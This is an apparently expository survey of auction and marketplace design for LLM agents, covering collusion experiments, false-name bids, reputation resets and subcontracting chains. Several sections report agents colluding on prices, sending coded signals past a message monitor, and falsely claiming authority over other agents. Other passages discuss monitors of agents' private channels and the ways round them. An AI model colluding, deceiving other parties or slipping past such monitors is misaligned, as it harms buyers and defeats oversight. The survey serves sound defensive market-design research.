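*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes auctions in which sellers could message each other. Five buyers valued a lot of metal at $100, and five sellers valued it at $80. In each of 30 rounds, each agent could trade one lot at the midpoint between the matched bid and asking price. All the agents in the conditions below were copies of GPT-4.1. In the standard version, each seller could send the others one message per round.

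In the urgency condition, the company's chief executive wrote in a note that management was tracking the average price of the seller's trades and would decommission the seller if its margins were poor. In the oversight condition, another model read the sellers' messages and, if it found clear collusion, limited all further messages to five characters.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
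|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 |

With messages, sellers made more plans to coordinate and their asking prices drew closer together. But trade prices rose little compared with the variation between sessions, and the sellers earned less. Dividing profit by the margin per trade suggests they made very roughly 80 trades without messages, 43 with them and 23 under urgency, out of a possible 150. So these sellers were mostly losing sales by asking too much, which hurts buyers but is ineffective as collusion.

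The urgency result is hard to interpret because each seller was told in the executive's note to care about its average price, so a seller acting alone would also have held out for more. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers might have kept prices high without colluding. They treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand, so a price of $96 does not by itself prove collusion. The messages are better evidence, because even after the five-character limit, sellers sent signals such as a down arrow, apparently to suggest lowering prices.

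### Plans that agents do not carry out

Both of those experiments judge collusion largely by prices. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the harm to a shared task. It is the only one of these studies to involve task allocation, though it has no bids or payments. In one of its three settings, agents representing software engineers discuss a list of jobs, then each claims one. The team scores points for finishing jobs, especially important ones, and loses points for poor matches and for two agents claiming the same job. The other two settings involve scheduling hospital patients and arranging meetings.

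The team's overall regret is the best possible joint score minus the actual one. An agent's individual regret is how many more points it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a group minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose agents A and B could have earned 0 and 1 more points, while C and D could have earned 5 and 1. The average regrets are 0.5 and 3, so A and B have a coalition advantage of 2.5 points.

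Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they use it to collude. Across 19 models, another model's rating of how collusive the conversations were rose by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31 points (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there was no reliable sign that the pair benefited. The conversations may also have been fairly innocent, because a rating of 2 can mean coordination that might be normal cooperation, and an extra channel gives two agents more opportunity to agree on who does what.

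One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a gain of 2.18 points in a larger test. Nakamura and colleagues had picked it because it stood out in the first test, and they describe the result as exploratory.

When prompts told the pair to maximize their joint score, 15 of the 19 models gained some advantage, but agents often planned to collude and did not follow through. Two Kimi K2 agents gained little even when they could choose first and better jobs were still available. Some tactics backfired. Colluders that falsely claimed authority over the others sometimes both chose the same job, which raised their regret to as much as 2.65 times its previous level.

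In the hospital setting, colluders did the most damage when one of them controlled the shared supplies. The nearest equivalent in a task auction would be a bidder that also runs the platform or provides the computing power, and it would deserve closer monitoring than an ordinary bidder.

### Copies of the same model

Rival operators may build their agents on the same model, and those agents could bid alike without communicating. Suppose two agents' bids are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $40 and $60. In a first-price auction, the buyer pays the lower bid, which averages $46.67 if the bids are independent and $50 if they are always identical. Each agent's bids, viewed separately, look the same in both cases. In a second-price auction with only these two bidders, identical bids would instead lower the buyer's average payment, from $53.33 to $50, because the buyer pays the higher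 bid.

In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for correlations between the bids of AI agents in simulated first-price auctions. They gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, creating 60 agents that could not communicate. They removed the part of each bid that the order's visible features could explain, and checked whether the remainders were correlated. The correlation was 0.053 between agents built on the same model (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 between agents built on different models.

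The effect is real but small. If the unexplained parts of two agents' bids follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10, a correlation of 0.053 raises the lower bid by about 15 cents on average. The correlation varied between developers, from slightly negative to 0.17. At 0.17, the same calculation gives 50 cents.

Bids in task auctions could be more strongly correlated, because they depend on forecasts of cost and success. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors on forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 to 0.78 across independently developed models. They attribute this to forecasts having a right answer that all good models approach, which bids lack. Using different models may not help if several bidders underestimate the same hidden difficulty.

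None of this amounts to a plan to raise prices. In a stronger form of coordination, an agent would reason that its copy will think as it does, and bid high because it expects the copy to do the same. Correlated remainders are not enough to show such reasoning, since two copies can bid alike and still compete hard.

Xu and colleagues found that the correlation fell as they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and was about zero at a temperature of 1. A platform could require a higher temperature, but the bids also became more scattered as the temperature rose. In a task auction, that would send work to the wrong agent more often.

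### Which countermeasures work?

Adding bidders is the defense against collusion with the best support from both theory and experiments. If a fourth agent with a cost of $55 stays outside the ring of A, B and C, the price falls from $100 to $55. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites a classic result that one more bidder raises a seller's revenue more than the best possible reserve price does. An extra bidder helps only if it competes with the others. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, going from two to three sellers raised prices, so a platform should not expect much from a single extra agent.

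A reserve price limits how much colluding bidders can charge, so with a reserve of $60, the ring of three can take only $60 instead of $100. But if every agent's cost is above $60, the task goes undone, even if it is worth $100 to the buyer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, a reserve price made collusion among Q-learning bidders harder at a patience of 0.99, but collusion returned at 0.999. Agents that trade very frequently may be closer to 0.999.

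In sealed first-price auctions, members of a bidding ring are tempted to undercut each other, and hiding past bids makes undercutting harder to punish. The 7% result with unequal access to prices supports hiding them. But Banchio and Skrzypacz found that telling Q-learning bidders the lowest bid that would have won made their auctions more competitive. This information can help colluders detect undercutting, but it can also help a learning agent discover that undercutting is profitable. A platform would therefore have to test its own mix of agents before deciding what to publish. A platform that moves to first-price rules also loses the honest cost reports that second-price rules encourage.

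Reading agents' messages works better than limiting them. Oversight lowered prices in the double auction, but it had almost no effect once sellers were under pressure to keep prices high. In *COLOSSEUM*, a monitor read the private channel and posted any collusive plans on the public board. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini, this reduced the coalition advantage of agents told to collude from 3.8 points to 0.4. However, the monitor can read only channels the platform controls, and operators can talk elsewhere.

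In tests by Keppo and colleagues, an instruction not to collude took two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it. But the operator who writes the prompt profits from high prices, and Keppo and colleagues note that nobody may be able to verify what the prompt contains.

Statistical audits can look for suspicious patterns in the bids. For example, Marshall and Marx prove that if a bidding ring in a first-price auction cannot control its members, several of them must submit bids close together. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) proposes auctions that use a program's estimate of which bidders are likely to be colluding, but it is difficult to make that estimate reliable. An audit that checks one bidder's prices at a time cannot detect agents that merely bid alike, even with more data, because each bidder's own record looks normal.

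Comparing pairs of bidders can show that their bids are linked, but not why. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions in which specialist firms, not language models, bid to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Many pairs had highly correlated bids for apparently lawful reasons, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have to ignore any correlation below a cutoff between 0.50 and 0.81. Even the low end of that range is roughly ten times the correlation they found between copies of a language model.

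Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting independent operators instead of trying to prove collusion. On one day of the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 known or apparent operators. Grouping the identities by operator more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration, so a buyer who counted identities would have greatly overestimated the competition.

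## Can one operator profit by posing as several agents?

A bidding ring needs several operators who trust one another, but a single operator can get a similar result by registering under several names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) point out in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that such false-name bids are easier to arrange than collusion, because a new identity may require only another e-mail address.

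An operator gains nothing by bidding under extra names in a second-price auction for a single task, because a second bid can only lower the payment the winner receives or leave it unchanged. Extra names can become profitable when VCG payments cover several tasks.

### How two names beat one

Suppose a buyer needs two tasks done. An operator would have to spend $10 on each task, or $20 in all. A rival offers to do both for $12 but won't do just one. If everyone is honest, the rival wins and receives $20, the cost of the buyer's next-best option.

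The operator instead enters two identities, each bidding $1 for one of the tasks. Their combined bid of $2 beats the rival's $12, so they win. If either were absent, the buyer would have to hire the rival for $12, so each identity receives $12 − $1 = $11. The operator collects $22, spends $20 on the work and gains $2. The buyer pays $2 more than it would have under honest bidding, and the work costs $8 more than necessary.

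An operator that told the same lie under a single name, bidding $2 for both tasks, would receive $12 and lose $8. With two names, each one's low bid raises the other's payment, and the proof that VCG is truthful does not cover this case.

The trick also works for an operator that would win without it. If it could do each task for $5, it would receive $12 under one name but $22 as two agents bidding $1 each. The work would still go to the cheapest operator, but the buyer would pay $10 more.

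An operator can also profit by pretending that several agents share a job it does alone. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) calls this self-division. Suppose a job costs an agent $2 and the buyer's best alternative costs $10. Under one name, the agent receives $10. If it poses as a planner and a coder who charge $1 each, each receives $9, for a total of $18. Five identities charging 40 cents each would collect $42 in total. This works only if the buyer doesn't know how many agents the job takes, which may be common with software agents because one program can play any number of roles.

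*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes another variant, in which the operator abandons one of its names after the auction. Suppose the rival again offers both tasks for $12, a specialist offers the first for $9, and the operator can do only the second, for $5. With honest bids the rival wins, because the specialist and the operator would cost $14 together. But if the operator adds a false name that bids $0 for the first task, its real name wins the second task and receives $12. The operator does that task, makes $7, and ignores all messages to the false name. The buyer then has to hire the specialist for the first task. Even if the specialist charges only $9, the buyer pays $21 in total, compared with $14 under honest bidding.

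### Why no efficient rule can prevent this

A mechanism is false-name-proof if each agent's best strategy is to bid honestly under one name. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no such mechanism can always choose the efficient allocation when bidders can bid on combinations of items. Their proof concerns the sale of goods, but it also applies to the two tasks.

Two separate agents can each do one task for $1, and they compete against the $12 rival. An efficient mechanism must hire both. If the first agent's cost were $10.99, the mechanism would still have to hire it, because the pair would cost $11.99. Voluntary participation would then require paying that agent at least $10.99. The agent could claim that cost even when its true cost is $1, so it will report honestly only if it receives at least $10.99 anyway. The same goes for the second agent.

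Now suppose one operator can do both tasks for $1 each. It could pose as the two agents and collect $21.98, so a false-name-proof mechanism must pay it at least that much under its own name. An operator whose real cost is $10 per task can then claim a cost of $1 per task under its own name and make a profit of at least $1.98. If it reported its real cost, it would lose to the rival and earn nothing, so removing the incentive to use false names has made it profitable to lie about costs.

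Yokoo and colleagues prove that VCG is false-name-proof if a new bidder always adds less value when there are already more bidders. In the example, the trick depends on the rival's all-or-nothing offer. If the rival offered each task separately for $6, the two false names would receive $6 each and the operator would lose $8. Conitzer and Yokoo consider the diminishing-value condition of limited use, because people often choose combinatorial auctions precisely when some items are worth more together.

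### What false-name-proof rules give up

The simplest false-name-proof rule sells everything as one lot in a second-price auction. The equivalent for tasks would give the whole job to one agent. Extra names wouldn't help because only one can win, but a buyer could no longer hire two $1 specialists and would have to use the $12 rival. More refined rules do better in many cases, but their guarantees are weak. *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a rule for selling *m* items that guarantees 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value, or about 18% with ten items, and shows that no higher guarantee is achievable.

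For buyers hiring a team, Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues propose doubling a team's total bid for every member after the first. The bids from the operator's two identities then count as $4 instead of $2. They still beat the rival, but each identity receives only $5, the most it could have bid and still won. The operator loses $10, so it has no reason to pose as two agents.

This rule treats real teams just as harshly. Twenty specialists who would do a job for $1 each would count as costing almost $10.5 million, and the buyer would hire a generalist at any price below that. Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof mechanism that always hires somebody can avoid penalties on this scale. When an agent splits in two, the mechanism must not pay the two halves more than it would have paid the whole, so the most that at least one half can bid and still win must be no more than 50%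 of the original agent's limit. After ten splits, some piece has a limit below a thousandth of the original. If a real agent in that position costs slightly more than its limit, the mechanism rejects a cheap team and hires a far more expensive alternative.

Their second mechanism avoids such extreme payments by sometimes hiring nobody. The buyer sets a reserve price, and the mechanism adds half of it to the bid of a two-member team, three quarters to that of a three-member team, and so on. If every team's adjusted total exceeds the reserve price, the buyer hires nobody. With a $30 reserve, the operator's two identities have an adjusted total of $17 and lose to the rival. Unlike the doubling rule, this mechanism also protects the buyer when an operator controls several agents that could work on different teams.

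The loss of total gain in ordinary cases seems bearable. Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues simulated 100 purchases of a route through a random network, with no cheating. The second mechanism achieved about 80% of VCG's total gain on average, and about 60% at worst.

### Dropping a bad record

Easily obtained identities also weaken reputation. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large group whose members meet at random and can either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn one point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns two points and the cooperator loses one, while two cheats earn nothing. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name.

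If members can't change their names, everyone can cooperate all the time, because the others can punish a cheat at the next meeting. A cheat that can freely take a new name avoids this punishment, because it is treated like any other newcomer. The group can remove the benefit of starting again by having established members cheat newcomers at first, which newcomers accept in order to earn a good name. But honest newcomers are cheated too, and the two members in each of these meetings earn a total of one point instead of two. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few members are malicious or make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation.

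A task market could discourage agents from cheating and returning under new names by making newcomers do their first few jobs at a loss. If an agent can gain $50 by taking payment and delivering worthless work, those losses must total at least $50 to deter it, and honest newcomers must bear them too. Many rating systems are more generous to newcomers. A platform that starts them at the market's average success rate, say 70%, gives every agent with a worse record a reason to register again.

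### Agents that exist for one task

Reputation also works only if the agent is still there for the next job. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, observe that operators typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, which makes penalties against the agent pointless. Their framework automatically stops an agent when it exceeds its budget of tokens, money or time. This limits one kind of loss but gives nobody a reason to bid honestly. Penalties have to fall on the operator, who is still there after the task ends.

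A record of ability is harder to assign because it can become outdated when the operator updates the model. But if the platform clears the record after every update, an operator can erase a bad record by making a trivial change.

A platform could solve this by keeping one record for the operator and another for each version of its agent. The operator's record would permanently include abandoned tasks, unpaid fines and proven fraud. Each version's record would cover only its own success rate, which would be uncertain at first.

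### One operator behind nine of twelve sellers

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, tested how language-model buyers cope with an operator that uses many names. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and one deceptive operator controlled 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. All its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better and varied its writing style so that its sellers seemed unrelated. A buyer could see up to five listings at a time, along with each seller's rating (the share of its last ten votes that were positive). When the rating of one of the operator's sellers fell below 0.3, the operator replaced that name with a new one that started at 0.8.

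With three false sellers, the operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue, whichever model the buyers used. With nine, it controlled three quarters of the sellers but took only 10% to 17% of the revenue, so the buyers avoided much of the fraud. Buyers using Claude Sonnet or GPT fell for more of it than those using Gemini.

Buyers also made fewer bids, down from about ten per round with three false sellers to six with nine. Karten and colleagues attribute this to buyers' growing reluctance to bid on suspicious listings. But the number of honest sellers also fell, from nine to three. If all sellers list equally often, a buyer looking at five random listings would see one or two honest ones instead of almost four. Some of the drop would therefore have happened even if buyers could spot every fraud.

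Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the false sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this difference systematically. A buyer could have avoided many of the false sellers by rejecting any rating below 0.7, but it would still have accepted each new false name, which started at 0.8. Requiring more than 0.8 would have excluded the new false names, along with any honest newcomer with the same starting rating. Friedman and Resnick describe this problem.

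Karten and colleagues then gave buyers extra instructions, called the Skeptical Guardian, to compare the price with the normal range for the claimed condition, consider the seller's rating and learn from their own past purchases. With six false sellers and Gemini buyers, the instructions cut the operator's share of revenue by roughly 30% without much effect on the amount of trade. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

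Specially training a small model helped less. Its detection rate for false sellers rose from 88% to 92%, but its fraudulent purchase rate was still 11%. It also bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time.

The main experiment had only three runs per setting. Sellers set their own prices, so the results concern fake reputations, not the false-name bids that exploit VCG payments.

### Verification, deposits and ledgers

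The most direct remedy is to find out who owns each identity. Conitzer and Yokoo show that the buyer doesn't have to check every bidder. In the two-task example, it can ask both $1 bidders for proof of ownership before confirming the award. The operator can answer for only one of them, so the buyer removes the other and reruns the auction, which the rival wins. In general, to make posing as several agents unprofitable, the buyer must check at least two bids in every group that one operator could have profited by submitting, and this is always enough.

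The method assumes that an operator cannot produce two separate proofs of identity. A company with several subsidiaries might be able to, so a platform would have to trace ownership to the parent company. Some of the older defences that Conitzer and Yokoo review make less sense here. CAPTCHAs, for example, are meant to keep programs out, but the legitimate bidders in this market are programs.

An operator can be verified without revealing its name to the whole market. Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted body issue each person a single pseudonym per market, using encryption to hide the link to the real identity. A cheat could then not return under a new pseudonym. In a task auction, the pseudonym would have to be issued to the operator rather than to each agent, because an operator can copy its agent at will.

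Charging for each identity is simpler. In the two-task example, a $3 fee for the second name would exceed the operator's $2 gain. But an operator that used the same two names in a thousand similar auctions would gain $2,000, so a one-off fee may need to be very large. Friedman and Resnick warn that entry fees also keep out honest participants who expect to earn little.

A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest operators, and it can deter those who would abandon a task or an identity with a bad record. It does not deter the basic false-name bid, because both identities complete their tasks and the operator gets both deposits back.

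Shared ledgers can prevent impersonation, but they don't stop one operator from registering as several agents. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which each agent creates its own cryptographic key and registers it on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The system then matches agents to tasks by reputation, skills and workload, without price bids. An agent's signature proves that it holds a particular key, so nobody else can impersonate it. But an operator can create a second key in moments and register it as another agent. An operator that can't rewrite a bad record can therefore abandon it and start again under a new key.

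Verifying operators is the strongest of these remedies because it works against both false-name bids and fresh starts. Deposits and ledgers are useful additions once the platform knows who the operators are.

### The OKX marketplace

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a test version of a marketplace for AI agents on June 30, 2026. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes one part where developers list agents with their services and prices, and another where agents post work, find another agent to do it and pay when they receive the result. Buyers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. Standard services cost a set amount per use, while payments for complex work are held in escrow until the work is done. However, *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* lists escrow and dispute resolution as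 still to come.

The OKX system does not appear to be a task auction. An OKX spokesperson described a process of quoting and negotiating, and Claude Marketplaces' *Okx Agent Task* likens the task tool to a bounty board, where one agent publishes a job and another accepts it. Agents may well compete on price, but the launch descriptions mention no fixed rule for choosing among bids and setting the payment, so the proofs about honest bidding don't apply.

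OKX addresses the identity problem mainly by giving each agent one persistent identity that builds a reputation across all its work. An agent with a good record then has a reason to protect it, but this alone does not stop an operator from replacing an agent that has a bad record. Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments* reports that OKX's agent wallet can hold up to 50 sub-wallets, which lets one program manage many accounts. A sub-wallet is not necessarily a separate marketplace identity, but buyers would need to know which agents share a wallet before treating their offers as independent.

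## Do the guarantees survive when the winner subcontracts?

An agent that wins a task may hire another agent to do all or part of it. Subcontracting was routine in Smith's Contract Net Protocol, but its nodes all worked for the same system and charged nothing. When every agent wants to earn money, truthful auctions at each level no longer guarantee that the cheapest agent gets the work.

Suppose a buyer holds a second-price auction between contractors A and B. B can do the job itself for $30. A can't do it, but knows two workers who can, at costs of $20 and $40. A holds its own second-price auction, which the $20 worker wins at a price of $40. The job would cost A $40, so it honestly bids $40. B bids $30, wins and receives $40. B does the job at a cost of $30, though one of A's workers could have done it for $20.

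Everyone was honest and each auction chose its lowest bidder. The job still went to the wrong agent, because A's bid included the worker's $20 profit as well as the worker's cost. If the workers had bid directly against B, the $20 worker would have won and the buyer would have paid $30 instead of $40.

A could try to pay its worker less. If it sets a reserve price of $25, the $20 worker accepts $25, A bids $25 and beats B, and A keeps $5 of the $30 it receives. But A doesn't know the worker's cost. If that cost were $27, the same reserve would leave A without a worker, and B would again win a job that the worker could do for less. No rule avoids this problem in every case. *COALESCE* cites the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns trade between one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value or cost. In general, no rule for such a trade can be efficient, truthful and voluntary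 for both sides without an outside subsidy.

Longer chains make the problem worse. If two middlemen stand between the buyer and the $20 worker, and each adds 25% to the price it pays, the final bid is $31.25 and B wins again.

A also has to decide when to hold its own auction. If it waits until it has won the job, it has to guess what a worker will charge when it makes its bid. It might bid $25 in the hope of finding a cheap worker, win at $30, and then have to pay the worker $40. If it holds the auction first, the workers must keep their offers open until the buyer decides, and may have to turn down other work.

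### Withdrawing for a penalty

Letting either side withdraw for a penalty fixed in advance can make such commitments less risky. The computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed contracts that allow this in the 1990s and called them leveled commitment contracts.

Suppose A has hired a worker for $25 and could replace it for $40. Another buyer then offers the worker $60 for a job that would take the same effort. Under a binding contract, the worker has to refuse. If it can withdraw by paying A $20, it takes the new job and ends up $15 better off. A receives the $20, pays $15 more for the replacement, and ends up $5 better off.

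The penalty for leaving has to equal the harm to A. With a $5 penalty, the worker would gain $1 by leaving for a $31 offer, while A would lose $10. With a $15 penalty, A loses nothing, and the worker leaves only if the new job is worth more to it than its departure costs A.

The harm is harder to estimate in a chain of subcontracts. If A can't find a replacement, it may have to break its own contract and owe its buyer $100. The worker's penalty would have to cover that debt too, but the worker may not know what A has promised to whom.

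If both sides have received better offers, each may wait for the other to withdraw first and pay the penalty, so both may stay in a contract that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser showed that, even with such waiting, contracts that allow withdrawal for a penalty can leave both sides better off than binding ones. These contracts can also make deals possible that one side would refuse if it could not withdraw.

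Withdrawal could be useful to language-model agents because they forecast their costs poorly. An agent that finds a repair far harder than it expected could stop and pay a known penalty instead of delivering bad work to save money. But if the penalty is too low, agents can bid on every job and keep only those that turn out to be easy.

### One auction for the whole chain

The mistake in the example of A and B happened because the auctions ran independently. Babaioff and Nisan's *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (2004) links the auctions at successive stages, so that the result of each one also depends on the bids at the others.

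Suppose several clients want a data analysis. Each analysis needs one collector to gather the data and one analyst to study it, and every agent can handle one job.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' values | $20 | $14 | $10 |
| Collectors' costs | $2 | $5 | $8 |
| Analysts' costs | $3 | $4 | $7 |

The first column forms a chain that gains $15, and the second forms one that gains $5. The third would lose $5, so the best result is two analyses, for a total gain of $20.

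The collectors, analysts and clients each have their own auction, and the auctions pass bids to one another. In the collectors' auction, the $20 client and the $3 analyst together count as one buyer willing to pay $17 for data. This prevents the analyst's profit from raising the apparent cost of the work.

With VCG payments, both worthwhile chains go ahead. Each client pays $10, but each collector receives $8 and each analyst $7, so whoever runs the market must add $5 per analysis.

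A second rule, trade reduction, avoids this deficit by cancelling the least valuable of the worthwhile chains and using its bids as prices. Only the first chain goes ahead. The client pays $14, the collector receives $5 and the analyst receives $4, which leaves a surplus of $5. No agent that trades can change its own price, so bidding honestly is still the best strategy, but the total gain falls from $20 to $15.

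That loss is small in a large market. With 100 worthwhile chains, cancelling the least valuable one loses at most 1% of the total gain. If only one chain is worthwhile, the rule cancels it and no trade takes place. Trade reduction therefore suits a busy market in standard tasks, such as transcribing recordings, but is useless for a single custom job.

The auctions must also make the same number of deals. Some well-known rules cancel a deal only in some cases, so the collectors' auction could make two deals while the analysts' auction made one, and a collector would gather data that nobody analysed. Babaioff and William Walsh later extended the approach to chains that branch and merge, such as when one job needs both data and software.

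These designs assume that units at each stage are interchangeable and that everyone delivers. But two language-model agents may produce very different data sets from the same instructions, and an analyst may be able to use one data set but not the other.

### Reselling unfinished work

The resale markets described earlier, in which each agent sells its unfinished work to the next, do without a main contractor. The idea goes back to the computer scientist John Holland, who in 1985 described a "bucket brigade" in which each winner paid its bid to the previous winner. An agent's profit from one step is

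*profit = reward for the step − cost of the step + resale price − purchase price.*

Most steps earn no reward of their own, so an early agent depends entirely on what later agents will pay.

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues gave what they believe is the first proof that a market of this kind can lead selfish agents to the best sequence of steps. They start from an ideal case in which each agent bids the total future reward the group could earn if that agent acted next and the best agents acted after it. The highest bid then always identifies the best next step. If winning were worth exactly this total to the agent, bidding it would be the agent's dominant strategy in a second-price auction.

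But nobody knows the total in advance, so the agents have to learn it through the market. Chang and colleagues use the winning bid at the next step in place of all later rewards. The last agent can work out its value from the final reward, the agent before it from the last agent's bid, and so on back to the start. An agent's best bid now depends on how later agents bid, which weakens the guarantee. Honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning it is each agent's best choice as long as the others also bid honestly.

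The proof also requires every agent to have an exact copy competing against it. Without these copies, the worse choice can win. Suppose a careful researcher can spend $2 on notes that the best writer values at $7 and the second-best writer at $4. A hasty researcher can spend $1 on notes that the two writers value at $5.50 and $5. The careful notes are the better choice because their net gain is $5, compared with $4.50 for the hasty notes. But if the best writer pays only the second-highest bid, the careful notes sell for $4 and the hasty ones for $5. The careful researcher can expect only $2 after costs, while the hasty one can expect $4, so the hasty researcher outbids the careful one for the job.

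Adding a copy of the best writer solves this, because the copy bids as much as the original. The careful notes now sell for $7 and the hasty ones for $5.50, so the careful researcher wins.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp et al.) explains why real markets won't contain such copies. The writer that pays $7 for notes it values at $7 earns nothing, so it has no reason to risk participating. No operator would copy its own agent and compete away its own profit, and operators will try to stop others from copying their agents.

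Without copies, there is a gap between the two highest bids. The platform could pay the researcher $7 and collect only $4 from the writer, but it would lose $3. It could instead pass on only the $4, but that leads to the wrong choice in the example. Gemp and colleagues prefer a first-price auction, in which the writer's whole bid goes to the researcher. This needs no subsidy, but the researcher still receives less than the notes are worth because writers shade their bids to make a profit.

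### A step with only one buyer

Shading is most damaging when an agent has no competitor, as in the simulated translation chain that collapsed. That market paid $1 for a text in the right target language. Translating French directly into English cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost only 2 cents in all. Each pair of languages had only one agent, so only one could buy the Spanish text. It cut its bid almost to zero, and the agent that had translated the French into Spanish couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt.

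Each bankruptcy then removed a buyer from an earlier step, leaving some of those steps with a single buyer too, until the whole market collapsed. Passing the second-highest bid on to the seller failed in the same way, because with only one buyer there is no second bid. An ordinary second-price auction kept the sellers in business only because the platform supplied the money, including 88 cents for the Spanish text alone.

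A few rivals were enough to prevent the collapse. Two of the four bidding methods sustained the market when each step had two agents with slightly different costs, and all four did when each step had four agents.

The payment rule therefore affects who pays the premium when an agent has no rivals. When a buyer hired twenty specialists through VCG, the buyer paid each one a premium because nobody could replace it. In a resale chain, an agent without rivals takes its premium from the agents earlier in the chain.

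The result also suggests that a bidding ring could deprive everyone upstream of income, because two translators who agree not to outbid each other act as a single buyer. Gemp and colleagues did not test how many honest rivals would be needed to prevent this.

### Resale markets on real tasks

Resale markets had mixed results against a single controller on the research task and HotpotQA. Gemp and colleagues also tried Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Three agents competed to propose a solution, three to check it and three to correct it. A tenth agent could bid to submit the current answer and end the work, so work continued only if some agent valued another step more than stopping.

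| Method | Correct answers | Corrections per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.2% | 0 |
| Always correct once | 70.5% | 1 |
| Always correct twice | 71.8% | 2 |
| Central model decides | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The auction's lead over each alternative was statistically significant, but it beat the central model by only 2.2 percentage points. Most of the advantage over the fixed rules came without extra corrections, since both adaptive methods left most solutions unchanged.

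In all of these tests, a small neural network trained on earlier auctions set the bids, and the language model only did the work. Gemp and colleagues did this because language models are poor at estimating their own costs and chances of success. The training method that did badly on the research task measured later profits against the large profits of the early auctions. It therefore counted the smaller profits of a competitive market as failures and lowered its bids when it should have raised them.

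The design also handles only one step at a time, so agents can't work in parallel. Each agent considers only the profit from its current purchase and sale, not how a bid now might affect its rivals later. Like the other two markets, the mathematics market relied on a central model's ratings, so it was only partly decentralized.

Other experiments use different rules for paying earlier agents. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), a bid is the share of an agent's income that it will pass back to the agent before it. In one test, one agent turns a robot, another moves it forward and a third stops it. Each bids 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the highest bidder acts. An agent that pays a share of its income can't owe more than it earns. But a share is a poor measure of value when incomes differ, because an agent offering 80% of $1 outbids one offering 60% of $10.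 The prompt also specifies which bid each agent should make for each level of usefulness, so a high bid may reflect the instructions more than a calculation of profit.

Some evidence suggests that the auction itself helps, apart from the benefit of using several agents. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents use bidding and rewards to learn when their contributions are useful. When the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction, performance generally fell. However, as Gemp and colleagues point out, agents in that system don't plan their participation to increase their own earnings. The market drops those that run out of money. The experiment therefore tests whether competition selects useful agents, and provides little evidence about operators who try to exploit the rules.

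### Markets with subcontractors

*Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the example of A and B. As Gemp and colleagues describe it, agents bid to supply work at a low price, and contractors can pass tasks on through further auctions, creating a tree of subcontracts. One central model estimates what the work is worth, while each agent estimates only its own costs. Agents therefore can't win by exaggerating the value of their work, but every choice depends on the central model's estimates. This arrangement alone doesn't stop a subcontractor's profit from inflating the contractor's bid.

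*Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions*, a poster by largely the same group (Li, Li, Liu and colleagues), describes a similar market. A language model assigned to each job picks the winner by weighing price against reputation. The winner decides which parts to do itself and which to put out to tender. An agent that solves a task can also publish its method as a "patent" and charge later winners for a one-time licence.

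In simulations, the market completed a larger share of jobs than a central planner did, and patents reduced the total cost of the work. Specialists also earned money faster than other agents. But the market had both patents and subcontracting, and the planner was a different system, so the comparison doesn't show whether subcontracting helped. The proofs about honest bidding also don't cover a model that weighs price and reputation case by case, because it isn't a fixed payment rule.

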